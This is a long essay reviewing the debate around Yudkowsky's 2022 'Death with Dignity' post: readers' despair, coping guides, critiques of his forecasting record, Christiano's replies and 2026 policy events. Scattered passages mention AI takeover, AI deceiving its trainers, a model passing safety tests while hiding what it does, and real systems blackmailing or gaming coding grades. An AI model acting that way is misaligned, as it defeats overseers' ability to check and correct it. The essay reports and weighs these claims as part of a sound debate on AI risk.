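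The discussion under *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* exposed a problem with the metaphor. *Magic* players know what is in their decks, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive. One commenter wanted anyone who adopted the framing to first imagine somebody screaming "YOU WILL NEVER KNOW ALL YOUR OUTS" at them until it sank in. Otherwise, they might pursue the one out they could think of and wreck several they hadn't noticed. For example, someone who thinks buying time is the only out might accept terrible side effects to get it without asking whether other people have better ideas.

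Another commenter pointed out that one of your outs may be that the next few turns go better than you fear, in which case you should make generally good moves instead of betting on a particular card. This commenter thought that if the advice is really to learn more about the state of the game, the framing should be dropped.

Ladish had anticipated some of this. He wrote that playing to your outs could mean spending most of your time looking for them. In the comments he admitted that he didn't know of any, but he was working on things that an out would probably require. He also distinguished this from the comfortable assumptions Yudkowsky had warned about. Any plan that saves humanity will probably need several things to go right, so he thought it was legitimate to work on one of them even if the others seemed unlikely. This is a good answer if the work is necessary, but people with a favorite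 scheme usually think it is, so the distinction may not restrain those who most need it.

Some critics worried about what would happen if many people adopted Ladish's alternative slogan, "play to your outs." One agreed with him that "die with dignity" was a bad slogan, but imagined a hundred people without shared leadership all playing to their outs and getting in one another's way. He or she suspected that readers liked the new phrase because it was less depressing, not because it pointed them toward useful work. Another noted that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving alignment, so even a few people with reckless plans could do more harm than many others did good. Ladish accepted the concern, but took some comfort that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway.

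The best defense of "dignity" in this discussion was that people can detect it more easily than they can detect small changes in the odds. If you ask which of two plans makes extinction less likely, the answer may be that humanity has a 0 percent chance of survival either way. You may still have a clear opinion about which plan is more dignified, and choosing the more dignified one each time could eventually improve the odds. The commenter who proposed this called it the crux, and thought the framing made no sense to anyone who didn't accept it. The claim is plausible for some choices, since most people can see that heeding a warning is more dignified than ignoring it. But it's hard to see how a sense of dignity would help anyone choose between two technical research programs.

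Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was counterproductive for him, and somewhat confident that "outs" would help people like him. He was not very confident that everybody should switch.

### What readers said the post did to them

The post brought one reader to tears. They thought MIRI's new strategy, if it was one, should include help with mental health, and guessed that the subject badly hurts 10 to 40 percent of the researchers who deal with it every day. If so, better guidance would make those researchers more productive as well as happier, but the reader suspected that such guidance would be too hard to work out to justify a large investment.

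Another commenter wrote that you can face reality without making yourself miserable. A reader answered that for them the two were "completely incompatible" now that the hero of the story had told everyone there was no hope, and said they were going drinking. The first commenter replied that the reader's best option was then to live in reality and feel terrible, and probably not to binge drink until the end of the world. Another reader found the post so depressing that they wondered whether to go "full hedonist mode right now".

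That reader recovered by deciding that nobody can accurately predict anything more than three years ahead, including the end of humanity. They still wanted people to work on AI safety. Whether or not the three-year rule is sound, someone who can't bear a forecast has a motive to reject it. Yudkowsky hoped his framing would remove this motive by giving people a way to live with bad odds, but it doesn't seem to have worked for this reader.

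One commenter had heard from three people who lost "the better part of a day or more" trying to put the post out of their minds. The commenter blamed its mixture of sarcasm and sincerity, and thought it was unkind to write so bleakly and confidently when many readers saw the author as an authority. But another user, Kenny, replied that he found the post perfectly clear and still expected it to ruin his day. If his reaction was typical, a clearer post would have upset people too.

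All of these people chose to comment, so their accounts can't show how common such reactions were. Readers who weren't much affected had little reason to write, and those who gave up on the subject may not have come back to say so. The story of the three lost days is also second-hand. A later section covers what people did with their careers and what researchers have measured about the effects of bleak messages.

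The accounts do contradict the commenter who had argued that the post wouldn't demotivate anybody because it gave people a goal within their control. Yudkowsky encouraged people to see the goal this way. He told them they could obtain dignity, and joked that anyone who helped humanity die with one more dignity point would personally die with a hundred.

This probably helps some people, but Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's odds of survival, and a researcher doesn't control those either. Someone can work hard for years on an idea that turns out to be useless. People do control how hard and how honestly they try, and Yudkowsky gives some credit for this too. He calls it dignified to make a heroic attempt at a warning system that fails for technical reasons. But a person who wants humanity to live may not find much consolation in having tried. One reader who loathed the post didn't want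 nonexistent survivors to remember them for making a valiant effort.

### Whether to voice despair

One commenter expected the post to strongly demotivate some readers and cause them psychological harm. The commenter still thought Yudkowsky should have written it, because they valued people honestly stating their beliefs.

The argument came up again in 2023, when MIRI announced new leadership and a greater emphasis on communications. One critic wrote that MIRI was therefore presumably open to criticism of its communications. Most organizations believe that good morale helps them succeed, and the critic asked what insight had led MIRI to think otherwise. The critic argued that if people needed to express despair to make progress, we would call bad morale "good morale". The critic had also found no case for despair in the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on how to think.

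The critic predicted that MIRI could only answer that despair is the most accurate response to the situation. That answer assumes each set of facts calls for one particular emotion, which the critic didn't think was true. The critic also saw a "Team Optimism" forming in opposition to a "Team Despair", and suspected that some people were adopting a mood to show which side they were on.

Someone replied that the critic had the history backward. According to the reply, optimists had long heard the arguments for pessimism without really thinking them through, and some of the pessimists eventually decided to be extremely blunt until people understood. In this account, the two teams formed later, as a reaction to the bluntness.

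This explains well why someone would state a grim forecast bluntly, but it doesn't really answer the question about morale. A doctor can tell a patient the truth about a terminal illness without breaking down at the bedside. Yudkowsky seems to have at least partly agreed, since he told people to have their breakdowns in private. But he presented his estimate of the odds together with an account of how worn out he was. One commenter who sided with AI_WAIFU thought the post was partly therapy for its author, and that people with energy left should understand this and press on.

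Still, a change of tone can achieve only so much. People will be upset to hear that they and their children will probably die, however cheerfully they are told. Those who believe the forecast need some way of living with it, whether or not it is right.

### Advice for people who believe it

Some of the most practical advice in the original thread came from Portia, a climate activist in the protest group Scientist Rebellion. Its members were deliberately going to jail, and she believed civilization could be ten years from collapse. She said that some activists had become too depressed to act, and that the movement had come to see this as one of the main threats to its work. The movement responded with task forces, training sessions, events and videos, and changed how it did nearly everything else.

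Portia's movement asked its members which useful activities they found most rewarding and could keep doing. They compared the actions that had harmed them with the ones that had given them energy, and tried to work out why they differed. They also asked what would have to change for them to continue for at least another decade, and how each of them could stop others from giving up. Portia reported that this was working but gave no figures.

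Her most interesting claim was that optimism is neither necessary nor even helpful for finding "the kind of hope that drives action". If she's right, AI_WAIFU and Ladish could have the motivation they wanted without anyone disputing Yudkowsky's odds. But climate activists can choose from a wide range of protests and campaigns, while many LessWrong readers in 2022 thought they could do nothing useful unless they were brilliant at mathematics. Chris Leong, another commenter, tried to fix this by suggesting smaller jobs, such as helping to run an introductory AI safety course or inviting two or three interested people to dinner.

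On 13 April 2022, less than two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, Ruby Bloom published *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* on LessWrong. Bloom told readers to be gentle with themselves, be patient about helping, figure out what worked for them, and avoid acting rashly or unilaterally. Bloom was inclined to agree with Yudkowsky, but pointed out that there was no broad consensus on p(doom), and that people should think it through for themselves even if there were one.

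So much advice of this kind appeared that *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (2023) collected it, sorting essays by whether they focused on well-being or determination and recommending Bloom's as the place to start. It suggested that some people would need time to grieve, others would need to practice goodwill toward themselves, and others would do best to face their terror and turn it into motivation. *Another Way to Be Okay*, written alongside a companion essay by Duncan Sabien, addressed people who were "pretty freaked out" about AI, the climate, pandemics or politics. Two years after Yudkowsky's post, *death with awesomeness* argued that he had the right idea but had forgotten about fun.

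By April 2025, Bloom had decided that the 2022 advice was fine but not a full answer to the "utterly crushing weight" of expecting to lose everyone. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* compares the feeling to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that you and everyone you know have it. Bloom had recently become a parent and didn't know whether the child would live to be a teenager.

In the guide, Bloom rejects most of the usual comforts, including believing something more pleasant than the evidence supports, knowing the truth but staying too distracted to think about it, and even taking hope from the thought that there's still a chance. Bloom thinks humanity is in danger precisely because so many people believe whatever is convenient, and doesn't want to join them.

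The remaining option is to let the painful feelings in. Drawing on acceptance and commitment therapy and similar treatments, Bloom distinguishes accepting an emotion from accepting reality, which people should try to change. Bloom thinks nearly every emotion is tolerable and that fighting it only makes it worse. Someone who lets themselves feel dread during a good meal or an afternoon with their child will sometimes enjoy it a bit less, but the dread is also more likely to fade into the background for a while.

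The guide then tells people to get whatever value they can, now and in the future, just as someone who lost $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire wouldn't burn the last $1,000. Bloom recommends sleep, friends, hobbies and playful thinking, partly because people who have these do better work. It makes sense to sacrifice less for the cause when effort has little effect on the odds, and to work harder when it has more. Yudkowsky also decided to take some time off, but he presented it as something he had earned by burning himself out, while Bloom presents rest as part of a healthy life.

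Bloom also warns that misery can distort a forecast. Depression makes every prediction gloomier, and people often prefer a certain disaster to an uncertain one, so declaring that all is lost can be a relief. Bloom feels this temptation but tries to resist it, tentatively putting humanity's chances at 3 or 5 percent. Yudkowsky had warned at length about people who believe in a way out because they need one, but said much less about people who are drawn to despair.

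The guide is one person's account of what helps, and Bloom offers no evidence that it would work for the reader who went drinking. But it shows that someone can reject false hope as firmly as Yudkowsky did and still want things from the future. Bloom continues to work in case one of the assumptions behind the forecast is wrong, and calls this "creating space for miracles". Yudkowsky meant something very close to this by "dignity", but Bloom doesn't use that word, which put many people off.

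## The case that the forecast was overconfident and too readily believed

Other critics thought the forecast itself was mistaken, and that many people had believed it mainly because it came from Yudkowsky. In the April 2022 post, he only sketched a few reasons for expecting failure, and most of the post was about how to behave if he was right.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made this case in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), published on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. He wrote most of the piece after the April 2022 post appeared. He thought it reasonable for newcomers to defer to others to some extent, adopting their conclusions because of who they are, without checking the arguments. But he saw no reason to defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI for a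 long time.

In the discussion that followed, he explained why he had gone public. The April 2022 post contained no substantial new arguments but still caused a big reaction, which he took as evidence that Yudkowsky's beliefs influence people even without new arguments. He couldn't imagine the post having nearly as much effect if someone else had written it. He was probably right, but a forecast can upset people who don't accept it, and many who upvoted the post didn't share its estimate of the odds.

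Garfinkel worried that an exaggerated fear of AI would lead people to neglect other dangers, make them anxious, and make the movement look irrational or cultish. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. An estimate of 3 percent is as far from even odds as one of 97 percent, so it also needs good reasons. He had argued about the risk itself elsewhere, and here he mostly examined Yudkowsky's record.

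### Yudkowsky's earlier predictions

Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet, and guessed it would arrive by 2010. He wanted superintelligent AI to come first. Garfinkel understood this to be a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded, and it at first set out to build AGI itself. Garfinkel thought the example was informative despite its age because, like the current forecast, it was a confident and unusual belief that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

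One commenter compared citing Yudkowsky's early nanotechnology forecast to digging up a high-school essay that its author had already labeled a dumb opinion. Yudkowsky's website tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel rejected the comparison because very few people that age conclude that a technology will kill everyone within a decade and found an organization to prevent it. Bensinger pointed out that Eric Drexler, the leading authority on nanotechnology, had been nearly as wrong about the date. He also noted that Yudkowsky worries less about biotechnology than many effective altruists do. The nanotechnology episode is therefore better evidence that Yudkowsky expects technologies sooner than they arrive than that he is generally an alarmist.

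In 2001, Yudkowsky's institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It also worked on a programming language called Flare, which, according to its documentation, would solve problems that no other language realistically could. Bensinger noted that the institute had called its date only a guess that depended on funding. But he thought it was "very dumb" to expect its first untested idea to work, and that this was a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's reasoning at the time.

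Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson is harder to judge. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a few deep insights working in a basement to write an AI that could reprogram itself and soon take over the world. When Hanson asked whether economic output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said this sounded wrong except for the last stage, after the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel found even the milder version extreme and the reasons for it weak. Those reasons included that a person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte and that a small change in brain design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. AI progress since then has required enormous amounts of data and computing power, which Hanson had emphasized more than Yudkowsky had.

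People had already been arguing about this debate for a month. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, had complained that Yudkowsky talked as if he had an excellent forecasting record when he hadn't built one. In the comments, Paul Christiano judged that Yudkowsky had clearly beaten Hanson on how far AI would get, and called Hanson's method for reaching a 300-year timeline crazy. Another commenter, Zack Davis, recalled Hanson's prediction, since refuted by language models, that AI would learn to use CYC, a hand-built database of common sense, well before it could read ordinary human writing.

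Christiano thought Yudkowsky's side looked bad on the central question, whether a small group could suddenly take over the world, because leading AI projects already cost billions of dollars. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released the language model GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3. He expected teams of ten to keep advancing the field. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names in the credits for GPT-4, and Habryka agreed that this was evidence against his view. So Yudkowsky was right that AI would matter much sooner than Hanson expected, but seems to have been wrong about who would build it and how.

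Garfinkel's next two examples are about unsettled arguments. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50 percent in the early 2010s, when the usual argument depended on the assumption that AI would improve very suddenly. Many researchers have since found that assumption less convincing. By 2016 he was relying on theorems about consistent choices. According to these theorems, an agent that avoids certain kinds of incoherence must act as if it were maximizing some measure of value. Critics answered that one can infer little from this about how real AI systems will behave.

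Bensinger objected that Garfinkel treated disputed claims as established errors and then moved straight on to Yudkowsky's character. Garfinkel partly agreed, saying that in a second version he would add caveats to the example about the theorems or drop it. His last example, that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account, is weaker if some of them weren't mistakes.

Garfinkel had warned readers that he had cherry-picked the examples, that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better, and that there was about a 50 percent chance he would want to correct something. On the LessWrong copy of his post, a reader asked why he would publish something he knew to be misleading. Garfinkel later explained that after reading old papers and mailing lists, he had come to think that a dramatic and overconfident prediction guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. He wasn't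 sure he could defend this and didn't want to spend time on a full accounting, so he called the examples cherry-picked instead.

The claim Garfinkel dropped would have been more useful, because a person's main belief at each stage of a career is a fair sample of their judgment, while almost anyone who makes bold predictions has a list of bad ones. Garfinkel's list shows that Yudkowsky can be very confident and wrong about when and how a technology will arrive, but it can't show how often this happens.

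### How much the exact number matters

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who had debated Yudkowsky at length, agreed that people were giving Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but he downvoted Garfinkel's post. Ngo wrote that for anyone breaking new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people with cleaner records had never made a big claim. He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel replied that an innovative thinker needn't be good at estimating probabilities. He said the community already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the risk was closer to 5 percent or 99 percent.

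Ngo doubted that many decisions depend on this, but Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave the example of preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity. This work achieves nothing in futures where AI kills everyone anyway. If the chance of that is 99.99 percent, which Shah had heard second-hand was Yudkowsky's estimate, the work is worth one ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be. If the chance is below 50 percent, the work keeps more than half its value. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's considered estimate was nearer 95 percent and that the higher figure left out "miracles", but even 95 percent would reduce the work's value to one-twentieth.

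Ngo's answer was to give each worldview a share of influence, to be used on the decisions most important to that worldview, rather than adopt people's estimates one question at a time. Yudkowsky's worldview might then shape what promising new researchers read without eliminating the budget for pandemics. Shah agreed that this was a reasonable system, but pointed out that somebody still has to decide how large each share should be, and that Garfinkel was arguing Yudkowsky's was too large. Shah seems right, because although Ngo's system limits the damage from one extreme estimate, a funder who uses it still has to judge how reliable Yudkowsky is.

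Even Yudkowsky's defenders in this discussion didn't recommend taking his forecast on trust. Bensinger thought effective altruists deferred too much to everyone. He wanted much less deference overall, with a large share of what remained going to Yudkowsky, and hoped the post would wake up anyone who hero-worshipped him. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had been the best person in the world to listen to about AGI for about ten years from 2004, but still advised people to move toward "we're probably doomed" without adopting "99% chance of doom".

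### Kosoy and Christiano

Vanessa Kosoy, the alignment researcher who upvoted the April 2022 post despite disagreeing with it, put the chance of success at about 30 percent. A commenter asked which part of the usual argument she rejected. The argument is that somebody will build a powerful mind, that it will do whatever it wants, and that nobody knows what it should want or how to make it want something specific. Kosoy thought researchers might solve alignment in time, and that an aligned AI would then protect people from other AIs.

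She didn't explain in the thread how she arrived at a 30 percent chance of success, which is a pessimistic estimate. A 70 percent chance of failure matches the middle answer of the five MIRI employees in Bensinger's 2021 survey, though he had asked about a broader range of bad outcomes. But at 30 percent, people don't need a special measure to see the point of working on alignment.

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gave the reasons that the April post had mostly omitted. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On AGI Ruin* (2022) summarized its main claims. A powerful unsafe AGI would quickly kill everyone, so there would be no second chance. Only another powerful AGI could stop people from building more, and about five more groups would be able to build one within two years of the first. Safety methods that work on weak systems would fail on strong ones, and most existing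 safety work was useless.

Later that month, Christiano (2022) replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed that AI had a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity, that this could happen abruptly and fairly soon, and that experts probably wouldn't agree on the danger beforehand. He also agreed that many alignment projects weren't addressing the main difficulties, and said the COVID pandemic had made him less confident that humanity would rise to the challenge.

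Most of his disagreements were about what people can do before AI becomes that dangerous:

- Humanity has to succeed on its first try with an AI capable of taking over, but it can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then.
- AI will probably improve gradually at research, including alignment research, so it should be helping substantially before it can overpower anyone.
- People can usually check a solution much more easily than they can find one, so they could make use of an AI's ideas without fully trusting it.
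- Society has put very little effort into alignment, and MIRI's failures say little about how hard it is. MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established sciences routinely solve.

Yudkowsky often compares training an AI to evolution, which selected humans for having many descendants but produced people who use contraception. Christiano preferred the comparison with animal breeding because developers, like breeders, can deliberately shape what they train. He thought people bred for friendliness would probably be friendly, at least up to about the current human range of abilities, though the process might stop working far beyond it.

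Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky raised many good considerations but made "confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". He admitted that he stated most of his own points without arguing for them. But he was mainly claiming that people don't yet know how hard alignment is, which takes less proof than claiming that they will almost certainly fail. Ngo agreed with much of Christiano's reply and added that if Yudkowsky understood his own key ideas well enough to justify such confidence, he wouldn't have found them so difficult to explain.

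Another commenter had privately written a similar list of disagreements when "AGI Ruin" came out. "Why privately?!" Yudkowsky asked. He wondered whether people had been afraid to disagree until Christiano did, and told them to speak up. So he wasn't asking for deference, as Garfinkel had also acknowledged. But if researchers were keeping their objections to themselves, newcomers would have seen more agreement than there was. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a later LessWrong post, put the MIRI leadership's estimates of the risk at over 90 percent, still far above those of nearly everyone else who thinks seriously about it, including veterans such as Shah and Christiano.

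### Whether anything could prove it wrong

The commenter Jiro asked Yudkowsky for a date so that people could later check whether his April 2022 forecast had failed. Yudkowsky answered that his timelines were mostly not that short. In an earlier essay, he had said that naming particular years was harmful and had declined to turn his intuitions into probabilities. He admitted there, however, that he behaved like someone whose median date for AGI was well before 2050.

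When somebody opened a prediction market with a 2030 deadline, another commenter objected that the post says humanity is doomed, not that this will happen by 2030. The argument would be much the same if people were still alive in 2050. The market's creator acknowledged that if everyone died, probably nobody would settle the bets. That makes the forecast hard to score, but not meaningless. If companies build AI far more capable than people and humanity survives, Yudkowsky will have been wrong, but critics want a test that comes earlier.

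Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argued in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky's forecast can't be tested. They have an interest in the question, because they founded Mechanize, a company whose work critics say will destroy the world. Their paper criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will produce AIs with alien goals. They said the book offers parables rather than experiments. Its online appendix does list bad behavior by real systems, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic rants. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu replied that humans do all of these things, so the list is better evidence for humanlike motives than for alien ones.

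Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendliness proves little, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compared this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. They also rejected the comparison between AI training and evolution, because evolution can adjust only an animal's genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They expected AI to go through a long period in which it could resist some human control but not take over, which would give developers time to find and fix problems.

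One reply was that an argument can be sound before anyone can test it. If someone can describe how a very capable AI would deceive its trainers, it is little comfort that today's systems can't do so. When researchers do produce such behavior in an experiment, critics often dismiss it as artificial. Another commenter thought the word "alien" was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish goals would also be dangerous.

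The essay's two main complaints also conflict. It says that the theory makes no predictions about current AI, but also that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely observe. If the theory predicts nothing about current systems, their good behavior can't count against it. Christiano had put the complaint about predictions better in 2022. He said that if the last twenty years had really supported Yudkowsky's way of thinking, Yudkowsky should be able to make better predictions than people who think differently, and he offered to compete with him on any questions Yudkowsky chose.

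Yudkowsky has made some predictions that people can check. In September 2022 he bet against researchers finding, by the end of 2026, a useful pattern inside a language model that would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. His bets pushed the market's probability down to 25 percent. He also won a bet about AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad against Christiano, who had expected slower progress.

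In April 2026, a LessWrong user named lc published *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, which reviewed the technical arguments of "AGI Ruin" one by one but not that post's criticisms of other safety researchers. Lc still agreed with most of the list, but concluded that the previous four years of progress fit Christiano's views better than Yudkowsky's. In 2022, Christiano had predicted that developers would train AI on many small tasks with quick feedback and then combine these abilities in large projects alongside humans, which is roughly what they did. Lc thought that Yudkowsky's claims often depended on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", so that no evidence about existing systems could count against them.

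Commenters disputed parts of this. One thought Christiano was ahead, but not by much, and said he now gave only a 40 percent chance to the slow takeoff he had once expected. Another pointed out that AI could become dangerous suddenly even if its abilities grew smoothly. Developers might find one model after another safe, until a slightly better one learned to pass the tests while hiding what it was doing. In that case, people could infer little about the next step from several years of gradual progress, but that progress would also give them no reason to be nearly certain of disaster.

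### The post's predictions and the events of 2026

In April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that some people would understand why alignment was failing, but that "nobody's going to listen to those people, in the end". He expected more comforting voices to prevail. He added that listening to the people who understood wouldn't be enough anyway, because a less careful lab would soon follow.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They are colleagues of the managers who, in Yudkowsky's story, hear a warning and carry on. The letter shows that concern about losing control of the pace had spread widely among employees. It doesn't show that they shared his estimate of the odds or his technical views, and they asked for the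 means to slow down rather than slowing down themselves.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published in November, Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Rules that bind every company would address the excuse Yudkowsky expected managers to give, that competitors were close behind.

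But Amodei opposes a general pause, and his waiting period is no longer than the three months that Yudkowsky dismissed in 2021 as too short for aligning a powerful system. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were writing rules to suit themselves. So if the prediction that nobody would listen meant that the people running the companies would ignore the subject, it was wrong. It is still unclear whether they will act on the warnings "in the end", and that phrase makes the prediction hard to refute before then.

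Christiano's change of tone is more awkward for the critics, since he had made the most detailed case against Yudkowsky's confidence. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an AI Impacts interview from before the April 2022 post, he discussed a risk of around 10 percent, and more if AI came soon. Forbes Australia reported that he told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worried that training rewards AI for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

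Christiano's 2026 warning counts against anyone who took his 2022 reply as a reason to relax. But it is a smaller concession to Yudkowsky than it might seem, because Christiano had already said in 2022 that AI had a good chance of taking power from humanity. He gave no percentage in the reported remark, and a takeover might not kill everyone. A warning from 2026 also can't show that what people knew in 2022 justified near-certainty.

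How hard people should work also depends on whether the situation is hopeless or only very risky. Yudkowsky eased off once humanity's chance of survival no longer seemed to be around 50 percent, where he thought effort mattered most. Someone who accepts his reasoning but thinks the odds are still near 50 percent should work hard.

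## The charge that the message belongs to a cult

In the comments on the April 2022 post, a user named Yitz described a brother who had decided not to worry about AI. The brother saw Yudkowsky as a respected alarmist who also gave off "culty" and "obviously wrong" vibes, and cited two main examples. Yudkowsky had once banned discussion on LessWrong of Roko's Basilisk, the idea that a future AI might punish people who knew about it and didn't help create it. He had also run experiments in which he played a captive AI trying to persuade someone to release it, and he wouldn't publish the conversations.

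Yitz didn't blame the brother for staying away from what looked to him like a doomsday cult. Another commenter replied that it would be the only cult with no required contributions, no formal hierarchy, and no promise of salvation or supernatural powers.

People who call a group a doomsday cult may mean that its members let a revered leader think for them, or that insiders claim to know the end is near. They may also mean that the group takes over members' lives, punishes doubt, or cuts people off from outsiders. A group can have any of these traits without the others, so it makes sense to check them separately.

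### Letting Yudkowsky decide

One reader who upvoted the post simply adopted the scenario that Yudkowsky and MIRI thought most likely, explaining that their reasoning had seemed very good whenever the reader could examine it. People trust their doctors on similar grounds, though Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's record didn't justify special trust.

Yudkowsky sometimes wrote as if he expected deference. In the post's imagined interview, when the questioner can't see why lying for a good cause would backfire, he tells them never to reason about expected utility again: "It is an art not meant for you." In the comments, he argued with people who thought an AI that replaced humanity might have something like happiness. He doubted they would still disagree with him if they knew what he knew about how minds work, which he hadn't published. One commenter was "getting really tired" of this and told him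 that if he had spent half as much energy explaining his insights as he had spent using them as a cudgel, people might find them credible. Bensinger confirmed that Yudkowsky had an unwritten theory of consciousness and said he would love to read it, but didn't think this argument depended on it.

But the people closest to Yudkowsky kept telling readers not to rely on him. Bensinger called him "still some guy who can be wrong about things". When a computer science student treated Yudkowsky's opinion as that of the whole field, Bensinger advised the student to form their own view of the risk. Christiano added that anyone who cared about AI safety mainly because Yudkowsky did should stop deferring to him and decide for themselves how they wanted to help the world.

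In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an investigation for the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan also found that Yudkowsky had little interest in running a cult. He has kept his distance from the community's group houses and institutions, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and discourages social isolation. Brennan is a rationalist, and the ten people they interviewed included former partners and the father of their child's best friend. These ties gave Brennan unusual access, but they are also a reason to read the friendlier conclusions with some care.

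Still, people can revere someone who doesn't want followers. Brennan thinks many newcomers arrive hoping that a trustworthy authority will fix how they think and give them a part in saving humanity. Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". The reader who adopted Yudkowsky's forecast seems to be an example.

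### Secret knowledge of the end

The April 2022 post resembles a prophecy in some ways. Yudkowsky announced that nearly everyone would ignore the warning and that all of them would then die. He called the few who understood "the last sane people". When a commenter mentioned a private draft with his full list of reasons, another immediately asked for a copy to "perv out on how doomed we are".

Readers used religious language too, though often as a joke. When one reader said his father had told him to pray, another replied, "There are no atheists in god-building doomsday cults." The same commenter wrote elsewhere in the thread that an AI might "become a god", and would happily have accepted even odds of heaven or extinction.

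A doomsday prophet usually offers believers a way to be saved, but Yudkowsky expected believers to die along with everyone else. He based his prediction on how engineers train AI and how companies compete, which outsiders can dispute, rather than on a revelation. He published a list of his reasons in June 2022, and Christiano and others publicly disagreed with much of it.

Secrecy is a harder problem when a researcher thinks publishing an idea could help somebody build a dangerous AI. They have to ask for money and trust based on work nobody else can see. Taylor suggested they could demonstrate what the secret makes possible, let an independent person evaluate it, or do similar, impressive work in public. Another commenter, TekhneMakre, called these researchers "sorcerers" and thought a community could pay them without believing their opinions or following their instructions. This seems like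 a good rule for dealing with anyone who appeals to private knowledge, including Yudkowsky when he did so about consciousness.

### Room for doubt and for outsiders

LessWrong users made AI_WAIFU's profane reply the most prominent comment on the page, where a group that punished doubt would have hidden it. Another commenter wrote that seeing people upvote the post so strongly "makes me feel like I'm going crazy". Others loathed the post or told Yudkowsky that it was cruel to his readers, and their comments stayed up.

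Some comments were heavily downvoted, a few to scores of around minus 25. Bensinger asked users to be less "trigger-happy" with downvotes, because people who feared them might shape their words to win approval. Yitz began upvoting comments they disagreed with, and another user said the post had irritated them enough to make them more candid. Bensinger would not have needed to ask if nobody had felt pressure to win approval, but the request also counts against the cult charge because it came from MIRI's own communications lead.

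Some of the agreement on LessWrong can be explained without pressure to agree. When the commenter M. Y. Zuo complained that nearly everyone was too pessimistic, Alex Vermillion replied that the community had formed partly around a set of essays that tend to lead people to this view, and that one would also expect to find many believers at a Christian summer camp. The comparison means that an outsider shouldn't be very impressed by how many people on LessWrong hold the view, though Vermillion wasn't saying that it was wrong. Zuo answered that users normally debated the ideas in those essays, and found it odd that they seemed to have forgotten their doubts.

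The evidence that the post isolated people is weak. Yudkowsky did divide the world into those who faced reality and those who didn't, and he wrote about being overheard "by people less sane than ourselves". He told readers who insisted on giving his view a small probability to keep out of the way of "those gloomy people". But he didn't ask anyone to leave their friends or family. Cults usually make leaving difficult, whereas he offered unconvinced readers reasons to carry on as before and ended the interview by telling them to have fun.

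### Pressure on people's lives

Long before the April 2022 post, Anna Salamon had spent twelve years talking with "small hundreds" of people as they came to believe that AI might soon transform or destroy the world. She thought the process was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some could no longer buy hot cocoa without wondering whether it meant they didn't care. Others went to the beach because rest was on their to-do list, and couldn't enjoy it.

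These people gave up cocoa because they had concluded that every dollar and every hour might affect the fate of humanity, not because anyone had ordered them to. In the April 2022 post, Yudkowsky gave himself permission to work a little less, which should have relieved some of this pressure. But in the same thread, rank-biserial, the user who wanted desperate measures, proposed pairing researchers so that one controlled an electrode in the other's brain and could use it to reward them for working. Another user predicted that this would help AI safety by quickly producing examples of misaligned incentives.

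On 21 November 2022, a LessWrong user named Valentine described a similar experience of his own in a post called "Here's the exit". The worst of it was in 2015 and 2016, when he came close to suicide. Even how to deal with garbage at a rationality workshop had seemed directly related to whether humanity would survive. At times he found this thrilling, and at others he collapsed in despair.

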